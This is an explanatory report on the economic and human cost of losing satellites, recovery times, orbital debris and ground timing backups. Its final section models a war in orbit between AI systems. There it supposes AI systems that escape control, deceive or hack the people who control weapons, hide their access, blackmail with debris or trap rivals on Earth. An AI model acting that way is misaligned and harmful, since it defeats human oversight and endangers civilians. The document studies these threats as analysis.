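Losing missile-warning satellites would do civilians no harm on most days, but it would raise the chance of nuclear war. Ground radars detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, so leaders would have less time to find out whether an alarm was false. The expected harm is the added chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the harm such a war would do. Nobody can reliably estimate that added chance, so this loss can't be expressed as a cost per day.

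### Poorer countries

No comparable estimate seems to exist for any poor country, and scaling the British or American figures down by GDP would overstate some losses and understate others.

Countries with few guided tractors, automated port cranes or satellite-tracked ambulances would lose less in those areas, but other losses could be larger. In much of Africa and South Asia, the mobile network is most people's only internet connection, and in countries such as Kenya it also carries a large share of everyday payments. If a phone mast failed, a British family could use its home broadband, while a family in rural Kenya might lose its phone, its internet access and its means of paying at once. Countries with few weather radars also depend more on satellites for storm warnings.

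Money is a poor measure of these harms. Flytkjær and Sabri scale the value of a minute's delay to income per head. By the same method, a late ambulance in a country with a twentieth of Britain's income per head would count for a twentieth as much as one in Britain, even if a patient died in both cases. A low total for a poor country could therefore include many deaths.

### Losing satellites during a war

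Flytkjær and Sabri treat the outage as a standalone event, but warn that its cause matters, because a severe solar storm could also damage power supplies and other satellites. In a war, attackers would damage these systems deliberately, and the total harm would not simply be the sum of the separate losses.

In an invented example, an emergency call centre can answer 100 calls an hour and normally gets 90. Losing GPS makes each call take 15% longer, so the centre can answer only 87, and three callers an hour don't get through. If a war raised the number of calls to 135 an hour, 48 callers an hour wouldn't get through without GPS, compared with 35 if GPS still worked.

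| | GPS works | GPS lost | Extra calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, 90 calls an hour | 0 missed | 3 missed | 3 |
| War, 135 calls an hour | 35 missed | 48 missed | 13 |

The same loss of GPS does more than four times as much harm in war, because the centre has no spare capacity left. Hospitals, repair crews and roads full of people fleeing a city would also have none. Backups would be weaker too. A phone company can't easily replace its clocks when the factory that makes them is abroad and the ports are closed, and the staff who would run a control room by hand may have been called up to fight.

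Some of the economic loss would be smaller in wartime. A port that missiles have already closed loses nothing more when its cranes stop, and if trade has collapsed, there are fewer ships to delay. Losing satellites could therefore cost less money during a war than in peacetime while causing more deaths.

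## How long would services and orbits take to recover?

Services and orbits recover separately. A jammed signal returns within minutes of the jamming stopping. Replacing a destroyed GPS constellation could take from about two years to well over a decade, and debris at 800 km can stay in orbit for a century or more. Phone networks could get accurate time from ground transmitters while that debris was still in orbit, and the loss of a control centre could keep a satellite service down even if its orbit was clear.

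The times below are rough estimates based on past failures and current production. They assume that the attacks have stopped.

| Attack | Return of service | Recovery of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Minutes | No damage |
| Intrusion | Hours to a week for control systems; weeks if users need new equipment | No damage, unless the intruder causes a collision |
| Strikes on ground stations | Hours if a backup centre survives; otherwise probably weeks to months | No direct damage, but satellites in LEO that cannot steer may collide |
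| A few satellites destroyed | Little interruption for GPS or Starlink; years for a one-of-a-kind satellite | Mostly a few years below 500 km; a century or more at 800 km; no natural recovery at 20,200 km |
| A constellation destroyed | GPS: about two years to well over a decade. Starlink: months for a basic service, about three years for a full one | As above, with far more debris |
| Nuclear explosion in LEO | Months to several years for services from LEO | Up to about five years for the radiation; years to centuries for dead satellites, depending on height |

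Engineers took between half a day and a week to fix the GLONASS and Galileo failures. Recovery from the 2022 attack on Viasat took longer because many customers needed new modems. The company shipped nearly 30,000 over the following weeks.

The estimate for ground stations is the least certain. GPS has two control centres, and most work under its next maintenance contract would take place at two bases, in Colorado and California, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026). If an enemy destroyed both centres, engineers with a copy of the software and a few working antennas might regain basic control within weeks.

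Writing new software would take far longer. Defense One's *Space Force wraps decades-long GPS upgrade* (2026) reports that the Space Force cancelled OCX, a new control system for GPS, in April 2026 after more than 15 years and $6.3 billion. A safe copy of the old software may therefore be more useful than a spare building.

### Replacing some thirty GPS satellites

GPS has 31 satellites for 24 main positions, so it could lose several without much harm, but the spares in orbit are old. Many of the older satellites have lasted about three times as long as their designers intended, according to Zoldi in *Lockheed Martin Uses Final GPS III Launches*. Their age supports a Lockheed Martin executive's remark to reporters that the constellation was on "borrowed time", though the company builds the satellites and has replacements to sell.

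Almost no GPS satellites are held in reserve on the ground. The tenth and last GPS III satellite was launched in April 2026. The first of the next model, GPS IIIF, was in testing in March and should launch in May 2027.

Even that satellite may not be much use in an emergency. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, described a plan to launch and control the new model with an extension of OCX that the Space Force was due to accept in the 2028 budget year. With OCX gone, the Space Force has to upgrade its older software instead.

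The Space Force has become much faster at launching finished satellites. Albon (2025) reports in *Space Force eyes late May launch of next GPS III satellite* that it planned to get one ready in three months instead of the usual period of up to two years. Officers told Defense One that they had cut launch preparation from six months to four. The two accounts presumably start counting at different points. Faster launch preparation doesn't shorten the time needed to build a new satellite.

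Money would not be the main obstacle. In June 2026 the Space Force ordered two more GPS IIIF satellites for $514 million (Singsit, 2026, *USSF awards $514m contract to Lockheed Martin for GPS IIIF*), bringing the number on order to 14 (Evertiq, 2026, *Lockheed Martin secures $514 million US Space Force contract*). At the same price, 30 satellites would cost $7.7 billion. Losing GPS would cost the United States that much in about eight days, even on the lowest estimate of about $1 billion a day.

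Recovery can go only as fast as factories can build the satellites. The table shows how long a country would need to launch enough of them, counting from the first launch. It uses the earlier model, in which satellites have random positions.

| Launches per year | 6 satellites: a fixed clock has a signal 92% of the time | 18 satellites: users can find their position 91% of the time | 24 satellites: 98% of the time |
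|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, the average for GPS III | 4 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 4 | 18 months | 4½ years | 6 years |
| 18, China's pace in 2018 | 4 months | 1 year | 16 months |

The United States launched its ten GPS III satellites between December 2018 and April 2026. The launches were not urgent, and some finished satellites waited in storage, so the factory could surely build them faster. China put 18 BeiDou satellites into medium orbit in just the year to November 2018, two on each rocket, but it had spent years preparing to build them. A country that began after a surprise attack might need an extra year or two to expand its factories.

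Timing would recover well before navigation, because a fixed receiver needs only one satellite to get the time. At four launches a year, phone masts with decent clocks could have satellite time again about three years before drivers had reliable satellite directions.

Shortages would slow all of this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Space Supply Chains* that GPS IIIF and two other military satellite programmes faced problems with manufacturing capability or capacity for some critical parts. Satellite builders compete with other growing industries for chips, electronics and raw materials, according to DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says* (2026). A lack of circuit boards has already delayed a set of missile-warning satellites. A war that closed ports or cut off foreign suppliers would make these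 peacetime problems worse.

Launch capacity matters much less for GPS. SpaceX flew its Falcon 9 165 times in 2025, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). At that pace, 30 launches would take less than ten weeks.

The weakness is heavy dependence on one company, which made about half of the world's orbital launches that year. When a booster fault grounded military flights on the rival Vulcan rocket in early 2026, the Space Force moved the last GPS III satellite to a Falcon 9, as Space Systems Command's *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline* describes. The switch worked, but a fault in Falcon 9 would have left no alternative of similar size. Launch pads are also large, fixed and hard to hide, so an enemy that had destroyed GPS would have good reason to attack them too.

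### Replacing thousands of small satellites

SpaceX's factory in Redmond, Washington, built about 70 Starlink satellites a week between December 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about 3,640 a year, according to GeekWire's *SpaceX is churning out 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond*. SpaceX can launch them nearly as fast. Starlink (2025) reported more than 120 launches for the network that year, and a Falcon 9 can carry up to 29 of them.

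At that rate, SpaceX would need about three years to replace all 11,177 working Starlinks. A basic service could return much sooner. Starlink began its public trial in 2020 with fewer than 1,000 satellites, a number the factory now builds in about three months. Today's satellites carry more traffic, but the network has more than 9 million customers, so service would be slow for the first months and probably rationed, with soldiers and emergency services getting access before households.

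Few other owners could recover like this. Amazon makes "tens of satellites a week", but the Pentagon orders its missile-tracking satellites for low orbit in batches every two years (GAO 2026) and has to replace each batch about five years after launch. Owners can rarely repair satellites instead of replacing them. Most satellites aren't designed to be repaired, and robotic servicing is mostly unproven, according to GAO (2025).

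Replacements launched immediately after a nuclear explosion in low orbit could be wasted, because the trapped radiation would ruin them too. In the earlier example, a hundredfold rise in radiation used up a satellite's protection in 18 days. If the radiation then halved every six months, a replacement would last about 11 weeks if launched after one year, about 15 months if launched after two, and nearly four years if launched after three.

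The halving time is invented, and the real one would vary with altitude. But the example shows why satellite production might not be what delays recovery. Operators could return sooner if they added shielding, though this would make satellites heavier, so each rocket would carry fewer.

### Could debris block the launches?

Replacing GPS satellites means sending rockets through low Earth orbit, which might be full of wreckage. They would almost certainly get through, because a rocket crosses the debris in minutes while a satellite stays in it for years. Forethought estimates the expected number of mission-ending hits per launch as

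*nσvT*

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* is the area of the rocket, *v* is the speed at which it meets the fragments and *T* is the time it spends among them.

Nobody knows *n* directly, so Forethought works backwards from its estimate of a satellite's yearly risk today. If the satellite has an area of one square metre, *nv* is about 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres that climbs through 1,000 km of debris at 2 km/s is exposed for 500 seconds, which gives

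10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one hit in 2 million launches. Forethought then scales this up for two pessimistic aftermaths of a cascade.

| Amount of debris | Expected hits per launch | Expected hits per satellite per year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| After a cascade | 0.005 | 2 |
| After a cascade with 50 times as much mass | 0.25 | 100 |

With 0.25 expected hits per crossing, a launch would have a 78% chance (*e*^−0.25) of getting through the debris, so a launch company would need about 1.3 launches for each success. A satellite that stayed in the same debris would last less than four days on average. In the worst of these cases, low orbit would be useless for broadband, but GPS replacements could still pass through it, though at a higher price.

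The estimate is rough, as Forethought admits, and some of its simplifications understate the risk to rockets. Many rockets coast for part of an orbit before their last burn, and an hour among the debris would be about seven times the exposure assumed. In the worst case, only about one launch in six would then survive. Rockets that failed on the way up would also add debris. Passengers would accept less risk than cargo owners, and 0.005 hits per launch, or one in 200, already exceeds NASA's limit of one in 270 for losing a commercial crew over a whole mission.

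On the other hand, Forethought assumes the rocket has no extra protection. Sharma and Baskar describe Whipple shields, which have a thin outer layer a short distance in front of the main wall. At orbital speed, a small fragment shatters when it hits the outer layer, so the main wall has to stop only a spread-out spray. The International Space Station has used these shields for decades. They add weight, but a rocket would need one only against fragments up to about a centimetre, which are by far the most numerous. Launch crews could time the flight to avoid larger pieces that trackers can follow.

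A cascade is therefore unlikely to block access to space. Someone who wanted to block it would have to add debris deliberately, and Forethought understates the mass required by a factor of ten. Under its formula, a launch would face 100 expected hits if someone released 5.8 × 10⁸ kg (580,000 tonnes) of millimetre-sized pellets, but Forethought converts this mass to 58,000 tonnes.

The slip also affects its other figures. Ten expected hits per launch would require about 58,000 tonnes rather than 6,000, more than three times the mass of everything now in orbit. That would take nearly 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship rather than 40, and cost ten times as much as Forethought calculates. Much smaller amounts could still ruin low orbit for satellites, which is why such a threat would be powerful.

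### Getting the time from the ground

People could get accurate time again without waiting for new satellites. If one satellite navigation system survived, receivers that can use several systems would switch to it, ending the outage for their users. GPS-only equipment would need new receivers. Better local clocks give operators more time to make such changes, from days with rubidium clocks to months with caesium clocks.

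Fibre already reaches most large sites, so sending time signals over fibre is the natural first choice for phone companies and exchanges. It's less useful in remote places, and a war could cut the cables or the power to the equipment along them.

Ground radio can fill those gaps. The best-developed system is eLoran, a modern version of the Loran network that guided ships before GPS. Its transmitters broadcast at about 100 kHz, a frequency low enough for the signal to follow the curve of the Earth for 1,000 km or more. The signal takes about 2,700 µs to travel 800 km, and a fixed receiver subtracts that delay, which is calculated from its known distance to the transmitter. Soil and weather change the delay slightly, but with local corrections the time can be accurate to about 0.1 µs, well within what phone masts need.

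eLoran is hard to jam, partly because its signal is far stronger than that of GPS when it reaches users. Its wavelength is also 3 km, so an efficient jamming antenna would be hundreds of metres tall and easy to find. The eLoran transmitters are also large and easy to find, so an enemy could bomb them. The transmitters also need atomic clocks that don't rely on GPS.

A transmitter with a range of 1,000 km covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, so the 48 contiguous US states would need at least three, and more in practice because their coverage has to overlap. Installing receivers would be a bigger job than building the transmitters. The United States has more than 447,000 mobile sites, and 1,000 crews each fitting new receivers at two sites a day would need over seven months. If users installed the backup only after the satellites were lost, it would come too late to help for most of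 the first year.

Countries have made very uneven progress.

| Place | Ground-based timing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | No national system. The government closed its Loran stations in 2010 and never built the backup that a 2018 law called for by the end of 2020. Some companies buy time over fibre. |
| United Kingdom | One old Loran transmitter, at Anthorn in Cumbria, and time over fibre for financial firms. In late 2025 the government announced £155 million for backups, including eLoran and a network of national clocks. |
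| European Union | No EU-wide ground radio since the last Loran stations closed at the end of 2015. Several national laboratories send time over fibre, and the Commission's researchers have tested commercial alternatives. |
| China | The most complete system: older Loran stations, new transmitters to cover the west, and a fibre timing network planned to be about 20,000 km long. |
| South Korea | Two converted Loran stations and a test transmitter at Incheon, built after repeated GPS jamming by North Korea. |

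The United States has been slow to build a national backup mostly because of disagreement over who should pay for it. Phone companies, power companies and banks would all benefit, but none of them has much reason to fund it for the others, and Congress never provided enough money. South Korea had a more immediate reason to act because its ships and aircraft were already losing their signals.

These backups could shorten a timing outage from years to weeks, or prevent one, but they would help less with navigation. An eLoran receiver needs signals from at least three transmitters to find its position. Near a harbour with local corrections, it is typically accurate to 10 or 20 metres, which would help a ship but not an automated crane. It is less accurate elsewhere.

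### Removing the debris

Cleaning up an orbit is much harder than restoring a service. According to Gopalan and Honnappa, nobody had removed a piece of debris from orbit by 2026. Some missions have come close. In 1984, Space Shuttle astronauts brought home two satellites stranded in the wrong orbit, and China's SJ-21 later moved a dead satellite but left it in space.

The Japanese company Astroscale has come closest to removing debris from low orbit. In 2024 its ADRAS-J spacecraft flew up to a spent Japanese rocket stage and inspected it. A second spacecraft, planned for launch in Japanese fiscal year 2027, is meant to grab the same stage and bring it down. This is difficult because a dead stage may be tumbling and has nothing designed for a spacecraft to hold. Another Astroscale mission, planned for the following fiscal year, will collect dead satellites that carry a magnetic docking plate,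 which very few do.

ESA plans to launch ClearSpace-1 in 2028 to remove a single object from orbit. It has awarded the main contract, worth €102 million, according to SatNews' *GAO Finds Pentagon Lacks Coordinated View of Military Space Supply Chain Risks* (2026). Gopalan and Honnappa put the cost of each such mission at around $100 million.

That can be good value for a large object removed before a collision. Astroscale's target weighs about 3 tonnes. By NASA's formula, shattering it would create about 2,000 pieces larger than 10 cm, so removing it whole costs about $50,000 per piece prevented. Collecting the same pieces afterwards at $100 million each would cost $200 billion. At current prices, removing 50 such objects would cost about $5 billion, which is less than Britain would lose in a week without satellite navigation, according to the British estimate. The price should fall if companies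 build removal craft in series.

Removing fragments with spacecraft is uneconomical because each fragment has its own orbit. Moving from one orbital plane to another uses so much fuel that a removal craft could visit only a few pieces, and it usually couldn't find those smaller than about 10 cm. After a war, rivals might also mistake a removal craft for a weapon.

A large panel that swept up whatever hit it would do no better. If the 230 million pieces between 1 mm and 1 cm in ESA's estimate were spread evenly through low orbit, a panel 100 metres on each side, meeting them at 10 km/s, would hit nearly 600 a year. It would need about 4,000 years to collect 1% of them, and any larger object that struck it would create more debris.

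Engineers have also proposed lasers that would vaporise material on one side of a fragment, pushing it into a lower orbit. A laser could move many fragments without chasing them, but operators would first have to find each one and hold the beam on it, and no one has shown this working in orbit. Only drag has removed small fragments in any number so far, so an orbit at 450 km could be usable again within a few years of a war, while one at 900 km would stay dangerous for generations.

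## How would a war between AI systems change the danger in orbit?

Nobody seems to have published a model of a war in orbit between AI systems, so any claim about how they would treat satellites must be inferred from the behaviour of states, studies of AI that escapes human control, and orbital physics. The weapons and debris would be the same as in a war between states, but AI systems might be more or less willing to use those weapons. That probably depends on whether they need satellites, rockets or a working human economy.

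### What has held states back

No state has fired a missile at another state's satellite. The Federation of American Scientists notes that doing so would be a clear use of force under international law and would invite retaliation.

States also worry about damaging their own satellites. In the 1960s the United States had a nuclear anti-satellite system called Program 437. American scientists already knew that such explosions could destroy American satellites too, and officials thought the system had very limited use, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Even so, the Soviet Union probably used Program 437 to justify speeding up its own anti-satellite work.

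Missiles that destroy satellites are less useful than jamming or cyberattacks, according to Secure World Foundation's *Space Sustainability and Policy*, because an attack would also harm neutral countries and everyone would know who launched it. By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had signed a statement supporting a halt to destructive tests.

Some satellites warn of nuclear attack, so an enemy who blinded them might seem to be preparing one. Forethought adds that losing these satellites, and those that check whether countries obey arms treaties, could make a first strike more appealing.

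International law places few limits on weapons in orbit. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing them in orbit. States have never agreed on general rules for other weapons there, and PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) reports that experts want to update the 1967 treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned missile interceptors in orbit, which would have included Golden Dome's, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

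Political restraint may be weakening too. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth has called for "total orbital supremacy" over China and Russia, and the Space Force is deploying its weapons faster, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Would a ban on destructive tests help?

In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. The UN General Assembly then voted by a wide majority to call on all states to do the same. Nine countries voted against, including China and Russia, and nine abstained, including India.

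Korda and Raju, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in August 2026, argue that states would give up very little by agreeing not to conduct destructive tests, because the tests have little military use. The debris can hit the tester's own satellites and those of its friends. A test is also a poor way to threaten one enemy, since it endangers everyone. Rivals already know from a country's missile defences what it could do to a satellite, and engineers can check a weapon with simulations and missile-defence tests. Korda and Raju add that the United States would hardly have made its pledge if it doubted its weapons would work.

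This is a good argument against testing, but if the weapons work without destructive tests, a test ban would only prevent debris in peacetime. Every country would remain as able to attack satellites as before.

Some governments made a similar objection at UN talks in July 2026. Several countries wanted a ban on destructive tests, possibly a legally binding one. Others replied that this would not stop anyone from developing, deploying or using anti-satellite weapons, and would not cover weapons based in space. Korda and Raju describe the talks as more constructive than earlier ones, but say countries still disagreed about which weapons to regulate, how to verify compliance and where to start.

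Events that autumn supported the critics, because neither the American weapons in orbit nor China's October test, in which a satellite reportedly fired at a missile, would have broken a ban on destructive direct-ascent tests. Korda and Raju would extend the ban to all tests that create debris, including tests of weapons already in orbit, and later combine it with limits on interceptors. The European Union wants both rules of responsible behaviour and binding agreements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026).

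None of this will happen quickly. The working group that holds the talks has a mandate until 2028 and meets for about ten days a year, according to a UN text in nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026). A test ban would probably restrain AI systems even less than states, because a system that is good at simulation would need fewer tests.

### Which restraints would bind an AI system?

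Every entry in this table is an inference.

| What restrains states | When it would restrain an AI system | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on satellites | It uses them for communication, sensing or computing | It runs on the ground and communicates by fibre |
| Debris that harms everyone | It wants to use low orbit for years | It expects to win within weeks |
| Fear of nuclear war | Its data centres and power supply would not survive | It expects enough copies to survive |
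| Treaties and UN resolutions | A government still controls it | Nobody controls it |
| Blame and isolation | It needs trade, allies or human helpers | It can hide its role, or everyone is already its enemy |

For now, AI systems' need for a working economy is probably the strongest restraint on them. They depend on chips, electricity and spare parts that people make, transport and install. Losing satellite navigation would leave the power on but slow down ports, so chips shipped from abroad would arrive late. A system that controlled its own automated factories and mines would lose much less.

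An AI system whose only goal was to secure its supplies would count a delayed container ship as a loss but would ignore harm to civilians, such as an ambulance arriving late.

Debris would do little to deter an attacker that expected a short war. In the earlier example of a crowded Starlink shell where no satellite can dodge, the heavy fragments of one destroyed satellite would shatter another about once every five years, so the chance of that happening in the first month is about one in 60. An AI system that expected to win in a month could ignore that risk, although a country that plans to use the orbit for decades could not. Smaller fragments would start disabling satellites sooner, but probably not soon enough to deter the AI system.

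The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so it would apply to a government whose AI system attacked a satellite. But it offers no way to punish a system that has escaped from its owners.

An AI system that nobody controls would probably start with few weapons. The missiles that can reach satellites belong to a few armed forces, and an AI system without human backers would have to deceive the people in charge of them, break into the systems that control them or build its own. The more worrying possibility is that an AI system already operates a state's weapons when its backers lose control of it or tell it to win at any cost.

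AI systems might also find it easier than governments to avoid a war in orbit. If they could prove to each other that they would keep a promise, they could agree to leave satellites alone. That is speculation, and two systems with opposed aims might have good reasons to hide how they work.

### Why attack satellites at all?

Satellites can relay orders to drones beyond the range of ground radio and show an attacker where its enemy's data centres, power stations and factories are. An AI system directing thousands of drones would be hurt more by losing its satellite links if the drones needed constant instructions than if each could carry on alone. Its rival would therefore have a reason to attack those links before the drones arrived.

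The military case for attacking navigation satellites is weaker. Both armies in Ukraine have fought under heavy jamming for years and found other ways to guide many of their drones. Some drones and guided bombs still depend on GPS, but a worldwide outage would mostly hurt civilians, including those in countries outside the war.

Data centres in orbit could give AI systems a new reason to attack satellites. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for Starmind, a network of data centres between 500 and 1,002 km up. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the network as a "first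 step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power.

Armies already attack data centres on the ground. *Drone Strike on Yandex Data Center Triggers Widespread Internet Outages Across Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a strike on a site in Ryazan that disrupted online documents, file storage and bus ticketing around Moscow.

If an AI system ran largely on satellites, destroying them could destroy the system itself as well as its communications. An enemy could not do that with one missile per satellite. Stein argues that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the whole Starlink constellation, and this argument would apply even more strongly to a network of a million satellites. The other obvious choice would be to hack the network.

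Starmind would also greatly increase the debris from a war in low orbit. Lewis found that the constellation would exceed its runaway threshold even in peacetime. At SpaceX's figure of 3,000 kg per satellite, which Lewis cites, a million satellites would weigh 3 million tonnes, about 170 times as much as everything in orbit today. If operators lost control of them all and they moved at random, the formula behind the CRASH Clock implies that two would pass within 10 metres of each other about every four minutes.

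But Starmind is still an ambitious plan. If a Starship carries 150 tonnes, launching a million satellites would take 20,000 flights. If each satellite lasted five years, replacing them would take about 11 flights a day. An enemy willing to wait a few years could bomb the launch pads and let the network wear out, without creating any debris in orbit. For now, almost all AI computing is on the ground, where drones can reach it.

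Computers in low orbit might help protect it if both sides relied on them, since neither side could fill the orbit with debris without harming itself. The danger would be greatest if only one side had its computers there.

### Why quiet attacks may be more attractive

An AI system would usually have good reasons to prefer jamming or hacking satellites to destroying them. It could start and stop these attacks when it liked, and they would leave the orbit free of new debris for its own use. Hacking would also make it harder to know whom to blame.

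Uncertainty about what caused a satellite failure can delay a response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. Working out who was responsible was one of their main needs. If a satellite failed during such a crisis, officials might not know whether to blame a bug, a foreign government or an AI system.

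Hacking is also the attack that AI is most likely to make easier, because it takes mostly skill, while building a missile takes factories and months of work. The systems that control GPS are well protected, but AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have found large numbers of unknown flaws in important software. The old assumption that only the most capable states might be able to break in now looks less safe. A smaller country, or an AI system with no weapons of its own, might be able to attempt an attack that once needed a large intelligence agency.

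The same models can help defenders find and fix flaws first, and nobody has publicly reported an AI system breaking into the controls of a navigation network. An intruder that uses its access risks losing it, because defenders can then look for the flaw and fix it. An AI system might therefore hide its access until it mattered most. If so, a lack of visible attacks would be poor evidence that satellites were safe.

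### Debris as a threat

Forethought considers blackmail as one possible motive for spreading debris on purpose. Anyone who could ruin low orbit could demand concessions for not doing so, and the threat would become more powerful as people relied on more satellites.

Alternatively, an attacker could try to keep everyone else out of space. It would first send out machines able to mine, build and expand without help from Earth. It would then fill low orbit with debris to trap its rivals on the ground while it took over the resources of space.

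This plan seems to suit an AI system better than a government. Machines need no air or food, and an AI system might have no population on Earth to protect. A government would also lose its own satellites and anger every other country, which might not deter a system that no longer needed Earth.

Both would face the same practical obstacles. Hitting each launch an expected 100 times would take the 580,000 tonnes of fine debris calculated earlier, which would need nearly 4,000 Starship flights to carry. At Forethought's price of $1,000 per kilogram, that would cost about $580 billion. Other countries would notice, and could sabotage the launch sites or send up their own spacecraft before the orbit filled. Air drag would also keep removing the debris, so the attacker would have to keep adding more.

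An attack launched from a base on the Moon would be harder to sabotage, but Forethought doubts that it would work. Anything that falls from the Moon arrives too fast to stay in low orbit. It would have to slow down by passing through the upper atmosphere 10 to 20 times over three to six months, and loose grains would mostly burn up or end up in the wrong orbits. Spacecraft could carry the debris and brake with their engines, but their capacity would be limited.

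Shielding gives rockets another advantage. If a rocket expects *E* hits and its shield lets through only one in *p*, its chance of surviving is

*e*^(−*E*/*p*)

| Share of hits the shield stops | Chance of surviving 100 expected hits |
|---|---|
| None | Practically zero |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Forethought estimates that a layered Whipple shield around a Falcon 9 would need about 10 tonnes of aluminium in its inner wall, compared with 75 tonnes for a single plain wall. Even 10 tonnes is a lot for a rocket that weighs about 30 tonnes empty, although its fuel tank walls could provide some of the shielding. Forethought tentatively concludes that shielded rockets would get through the debris.

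Another objection is that an attacker able to hold off the rest of the world during thousands of launches could probably take control on Earth directly. That seems right for AI systems as much as for governments.

Blackmail is more believable because it would take much less debris, but Forethought is unsure why anyone would choose debris over other ways of doing worldwide damage. An AI system that could shut down hospitals or phone networks would have a faster threat that it could also withdraw.

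These doubts would weaken if low orbit became much more crowded. Forethought says that about a million tonnes of ordinary wreckage, broken into pieces of the most harmful sizes, could block unshielded rockets. That figure is probably ten times too low, like Forethought's other tonnages, so the amount needed would be nearer 10 million tonnes. A finished Starmind would supply almost a third of that, and an attacker would not have to launch any of it.

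### If people switch off the signals themselves

Governments might also turn off satellite navigation to hamper machines that use it. Russian authorities already routinely restrict mobile internet during Ukrainian attacks for a similar reason, saying that drones use phone networks to navigate or find targets.

Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt civilian life. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*, reports that some warnings reach people only after a strike, or never. State firms have gone back to landlines, according to Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026). The military benefit is doubtful. In RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026), the analyst Bob Tollast calls the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic" and says many Ukrainian drones have other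 ways to navigate, such as GPS.

If GPS were turned off as well, drones could switch to Galileo or BeiDou. Shutting down all four global systems, including GLONASS, would require decisions by the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. Even then, some drones could navigate with cameras and motion sensors.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, the RAND researcher Vermeer (2025) studied extreme measures, including high-altitude nuclear explosions and a worldwide internet shutdown. Vermeer found them unreliable and very harmful to people, and argued that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it damaged the AI system more than it damaged people's ability to respond.

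A long navigation shutdown would probably fail that test. An AI system in a data centre does not need satellite positioning, and many large data centres have their own atomic clocks. Ambulance crews, ports and soldiers would lose much more.

Shutting down satellite navigation for a few hours is easier to justify. Machines that relied on it would immediately be unable to navigate, while most phone masts could keep time with their own clocks until the signals returned. Jamming the signals in one region would have much the same effect on an attack there, without disrupting the rest of the world.

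### Three kinds of war in orbit

The costs and recovery times below come from studies of peacetime outages and from current production rates. The last row is a judgement.

| | Reversible interference | Limited destruction | Indiscriminate destruction of LEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Jamming and hacking, at worst against all GNSS | Attacks on a few dozen satellites | A nuclear explosion, or debris spread on purpose |
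| Satellite timing | May fail while the attack lasts | Continues unless the attacker destroys nearly all navigation satellites | GNSS time continues, but backups in LEO fail |
| Cost to people | About $1 billion to $10 billion a day in the United States if all GNSS fails; far less for regional jamming | Mainly replacement, at about $257 million for each GPS satellite | €10 billion to €20 billion for a week without satellite communications in Europe and Canada, plus unknown losses in forecasting and missile warning |
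| Return of services | Minutes to about a week, or longer if users need new equipment | Little interruption for large constellations; years for rare satellites | Months to several years |
| Recovery of the orbit | No damage, unless satellites collide | A few years below 500 km; a century or more at 800 km | Up to about five years for radiation; years to centuries for debris |
| Who might choose it | Almost any AI system | Mostly a system with a state's weapons | A system that is about to lose, or that needs neither low orbit nor people |

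Reversible interference is the most likely of the three because it needs the fewest weapons and harms the attacker least. But a week without navigation satellites would cost about $20 per person by the American estimate and about £110 by the British one. A week without satellite communications would cost about €20 to €35 per person in Europe and Canada. So in the first week, jamming every navigation signal might cost people more than destroying most satellites in low orbit.

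Jamming can stop within hours, but full broadband, imaging and weather services from low orbit might take years to restore.

Limited destruction would harm the public least at first, but its worst effects might come decades later. *On the Increased Risk of Kessler Syndrome by Anti-Satellite Tests* (Liang, Fanto and Signoracci, 2023) found that anti-satellite missiles can greatly increase the chance of runaway debris growth. An AI system could reduce this risk by attacking only satellites in the lowest orbits, but it would have a reason to do so only if it expected to need the higher orbits later.

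Interference could also cause unintended destruction. If two AI systems hacked each other's control centres to cut off drones, many satellites might lose the ability to avoid collisions. If every satellite in low orbit lost it, the first possible collision would be expected within a few days, according to the CRASH Clock. Engineers needed longer than that to restore Galileo in peacetime.
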